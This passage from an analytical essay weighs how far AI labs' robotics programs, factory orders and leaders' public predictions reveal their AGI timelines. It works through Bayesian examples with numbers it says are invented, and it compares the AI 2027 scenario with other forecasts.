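Bayes' rule gives the answer once the outsider has estimated how likely a program is under each kind of timeline:

P(short | program) = P(program | short) P(short) / [P(program | short) P(short) + P(program | long) P(long)]

Suppose half of all labs with short timelines see physical work as the next bottleneck, and 90% of these start a robotics program. Suppose the other half would rather wait for AI to solve robotics, and 30% of these start one. Then 60% of labs with short timelines start a robotics program.

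Suppose that half of the labs with long timelines have the money and patience for slow projects, and 80% of these start a robotics program. The other half concentrate on the products they already sell, and 20% of them start one. Overall, 50% of the labs with long timelines start a robotics program.

If the outsider began with even odds, news of a robotics program changes the probability of short timelines to

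(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 55%

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Short and long timelines each push some labs toward robotics and others away from it, so their effects on robotics spending mostly cancel out. The table adds two other observations, again starting from even odds.

| Observation | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if timelines are long | Updated probability of short timelines |
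|---|---|---|---|
| The lab starts a robotics program | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| The lab doesn't start one | 0.4 | 0.5 | 44% |
| The lab orders a large robot factory for delivery in two years | 0.15 | 0.03 | 83% |

The factory is much better evidence because it is five times as likely under short timelines as under long ones, even though few labs would order one in either case. About nine independent observations as weak as the new program would have the same effect (1.2^9 ≈ 5.2). Real announcements aren't independent. If OpenAI announces a humanoid because Tesla has one, OpenAI's announcement adds hardly any evidence to Tesla's.

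### What would be better evidence?

The share of a lab's compute that goes to robots is a better guide to its AI timelines than the dollar amount. eWeek reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. A $1 billion robotics program would be about 0.13% of that. If OpenAI gave a tenth of its training chips to robots, it would be holding back its main models, which it would be unlikely to do for publicity. But nobody can measure this share for a general model such as GPT-6 Astra, which both writes software and controls robots.

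A factory contract is stronger evidence of a lab's timelines than a research team is. A lab can reassign a team in a week, but an order for a plant that opens in 2028 will lose money unless the robots are ready to work by then. OpenAI has advertised for people with manufacturing experience, but this is a much smaller commitment because it can withdraw the advertisements at any time. Tesla's decision to give up car production space for Optimus is the clearest example so far of a large commitment, though Musk's missed targets show that a company can make one and still be wrong about dates.

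A factory is also better evidence of a company's robot timelines than of its AGI timelines. A company could expect profitable warehouse robots in 2028 and AGI in 2045. An outsider could learn more about the AGI date by finding out whether the company planned its factory around AI that doesn't exist yet, for example by ordering robots for jobs that no current model can do.

Deployment dates are useful evidence if a customer is relying on them. A promise to have 1,000 robots working in a named warehouse by a certain month, with a penalty for being late, would reveal a lot. A demonstration date reveals much less because the lab chooses what to show. A lab also risks little by making a prediction without a contract. Musk, for example, said in 2022 that people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years" (Fortune, 2025).

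A lab's cuts also help show its priorities. OpenAI closed Sora and its Atlas web browser because it needed the staff elsewhere, as Altman explained in The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, but it kept its robotics program. Either OpenAI values robotics highly or the program was using too little compute and too few people to be worth cutting. The second is more likely because robot training has needed few resources. Moving chips from its coding agents to robots would be stronger evidence that OpenAI values robotics highly.

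### Even huge budgets can mislead

Patel tried to infer Amodei's timelines in the same way, using spending on data centers instead of robots. He argued that if Anthropic expected a country of geniuses within one to three years, it should be buying far more compute, since such a system would be worth trillions of dollars. Its purchases seemed more consistent with expecting trillions in revenue to be ten years away.

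Amodei rejected this. He said Anthropic had begun 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue, which would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if it kept growing tenfold a year. But a company has to order data centers a year or two before it uses them. If Anthropic bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it, so he bought less compute than his best guess about AI would justify.

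His answer is convenient for him, because it lets him keep his early dates whatever Anthropic buys. It is also correct as a point about risk, and it applies to robots. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 60% chance that its robots will be ready when a new factory opens. It expects to gain $2 billion if they are ready and lose $5 billion if they aren't:

0.6 × $2 billion − 0.4 × $5 billion = −$0.8 billion

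The lab expects the robots to be ready, but it should not build the factory because it would need to be more than 71% sure of this, and it isn't. An outsider would therefore be wrong to conclude from the missing factory that the lab doesn't expect the robots to be ready.

### What the labs' leaders predict

| | AGI or something close to it | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI by the end of 2026 | A demonstration in 2027, common on streets several years later |
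| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About even odds within one to three years of February 2026 | Another year or two after that |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | About even odds by the end of the decade | Demonstrations of useful robots by about 2027 |

Altman gave his AGI date to TIME in August 2026, eWeek reported. He had been more cautious in late 2025, when he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no models could do things people cannot, according to Fortune. His robot dates have not moved earlier in the same way. In June 2025 he wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world", TechRadar reported. By October 2026 he was promising only "a cool demo in 2027" and did not expect humanoids to be common on streets for several more years, according to *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026).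 The article listed 27 open robotics jobs at OpenAI.

OpenAI's conduct matches the order of these dates, as one would expect if it thinks software will come first. It is putting hundreds of billions of dollars into compute that its language models can use immediately, while its robotics work is still at the stage of hiring and research. This doesn't show that anyone there is confident in the end-of-2026 date. eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had better safeguards, and Shontell wrote that Altman had expressed support for an industry-wide slowdown. Either the pause or a slowdown could delay AGI without changing anyone's opinion of how hard it is to build.

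The Next Web reported that Altman also said that same August that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He was talking about how quickly businesses change. He had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the economy soon after its release in 2023 but found that people kept buying from the same companies. Someone can believe that AGI is months away and still expect most offices to look much the same a year later, so the remark doesn't contradict short AGI timelines.

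Amodei has published more dates than either of the others. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* said in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". He told Patel there was a 90% chance of it within ten years and called one to three years a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing". In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* said it was likely if AI's scaling laws held for another year or two. He has therefore been placing powerful AI about a year or two away for some 20 months, which is a reason to discount his dates somewhat, although he told Patel he wouldn't be surprised to be off by that much.

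He has also explained why a country of geniuses could not change everything at once. *Machines of Loving Grace* argued that intelligence alone can't overcome some limits, because cells grow and experiments run at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly. Medicine was his main example in the interview with Patel. Somebody has to discover a drug, manufacture it and get it approved, and even the Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. In his June essay, he wrote that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he asked regulators to prepare for much faster progress.

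Amodei expects robots to spread in the same "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast" way. He told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, far below the annual doubling in some accounts of an industrial explosion. A lab leader who expected that doubling would have a stronger reason to own robots early.

One of Amodei's statements is hard to reconcile with slow physical progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as writing that, if progress continues, it can't be more than a few years before AI is "better than humans at essentially everything". Read literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing, but he presumably had cognitive work in mind or was allowing for the extra year or two.

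Hassabis, unlike Amodei, expects a breakthrough in robotics before AGI. In an April 2025 interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*, he predicted the breakthrough within a couple of years, with demonstrations of robots doing useful things, and AGI in five to ten years. At Davos in January 2026, he still gave AGI about a 50% chance by the end of the decade. The two forecasts differ partly because Hassabis was predicting demonstrations, while Amodei was predicting a revolution in the whole industry. But Hassabis's order also fits his lab's plans, since it already trains robot models and expects them to improve on the way to AGI.

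Lab leaders' stated timelines don't support the idea that labs build robots because they expect AGI soon. OpenAI and Anthropic both have short timelines but made opposite choices about robotics, while Google DeepMind has longer timelines and the most established robotics program of the three. Three labs are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that a lab's timeline alone doesn't determine whether it builds robots.

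### Why robots could arrive years after AGI

Altman's two dates look inconsistent only if AGI must include a robot body or change the world the day it arrives. If OpenAI had a system that met its definition of AGI without a body, it could copy the software onto more chips within hours, which it can't do with a robot.

Suppose OpenAI had AGI at the end of 2026. With its help, engineers might need a year to design and test a good humanoid, two years to build and equip a factory, and another year to make enough robots for people to notice them. Robots would then become common around the end of 2030, which is roughly what Altman predicts. Ubergizmo similarly reported that home robots were years away. Safety tests in homes could add time, because a robot alone with a toddler needs to be much more reliable than one fenced off from people.

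Someone who expected AGI much later could give the same date for robots. Sergey Levine's median estimate for household robots, for example, is also 2030. Robots could arrive in 2030 because AGI came in 2026 and manufacturing took another four years, or because robotics progressed steadily without AGI.

A change in the gap would be more revealing. If OpenAI announced that it had AGI but did not move its robot dates over the next two years, that would suggest that the system was not much help with robots, or that factories and data were the real constraint.

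### Robots in *AI 2027* and other forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four coauthors published in April 2025, puts software first by a wide margin. It follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain:

1. In early 2027, OpenBrain's AI becomes better than the best human programmers.
2. The AI speeds up AI research, and by around the end of the year it is superintelligent.
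3. In 2028, OpenBrain starts buying car factories and converting them to make robots that the AI has designed. Governments set up special zones with few regulations so that the new factories can open quickly.
4. The scenario projects production of a million robots a month by the middle of that year.

AI 2027, the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, features a fictional lab called OpenBrain that has extremely short timelines but doesn't make a serious effort to build robots until its AI can design them. OpenBrain's approach to robotics is closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's.

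The speed of the last step is hard to believe. A million a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière called plausible after three years of effort. The comparison is inexact because *AI 2027* also counts driverless vehicles and factory machines, and it assumes superintelligent managers. But even those managers would have to obtain enough gearboxes within about six months.

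In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group published a new model that moved its forecast for the full automation of coding from 2027 to around the early 2030s. The model focuses on AI research, so it doesn't establish when robots would follow. But if superintelligence has to design the robots, as in the original scenario, any delay in developing it also delays them.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. This doesn't mean the original 2027 date was right, because *AI 2027* depends on AI doing most of a software engineer's tasks, which include testing features and setting up computer systems. As Amodei had explained to Patel, an AI that writes 90% of the lines of code is still far from one that does 90% of those tasks.

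When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the researchers expected AI to do a good deal of physical work before it could do difficult writing. Their median forecasts were 2027 for driving trucks, 2031 for working in shops and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. Language models changed that order, but OpenAI's robotics plans, made in 2016, followed a view that was reasonable at the time.

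Forecasts of "AGI" are hard to use here because some combine the dates for software and robots. At the end of 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave general AI about even odds of arriving by 2031, but that question includes the model car test. If they moved the date four years later, they might have become less confident about reasoning or only about the car. A wider gap between this date and the one for "weakly general" AI would probably mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about robots relative to software, though the questions also differ in other ways.
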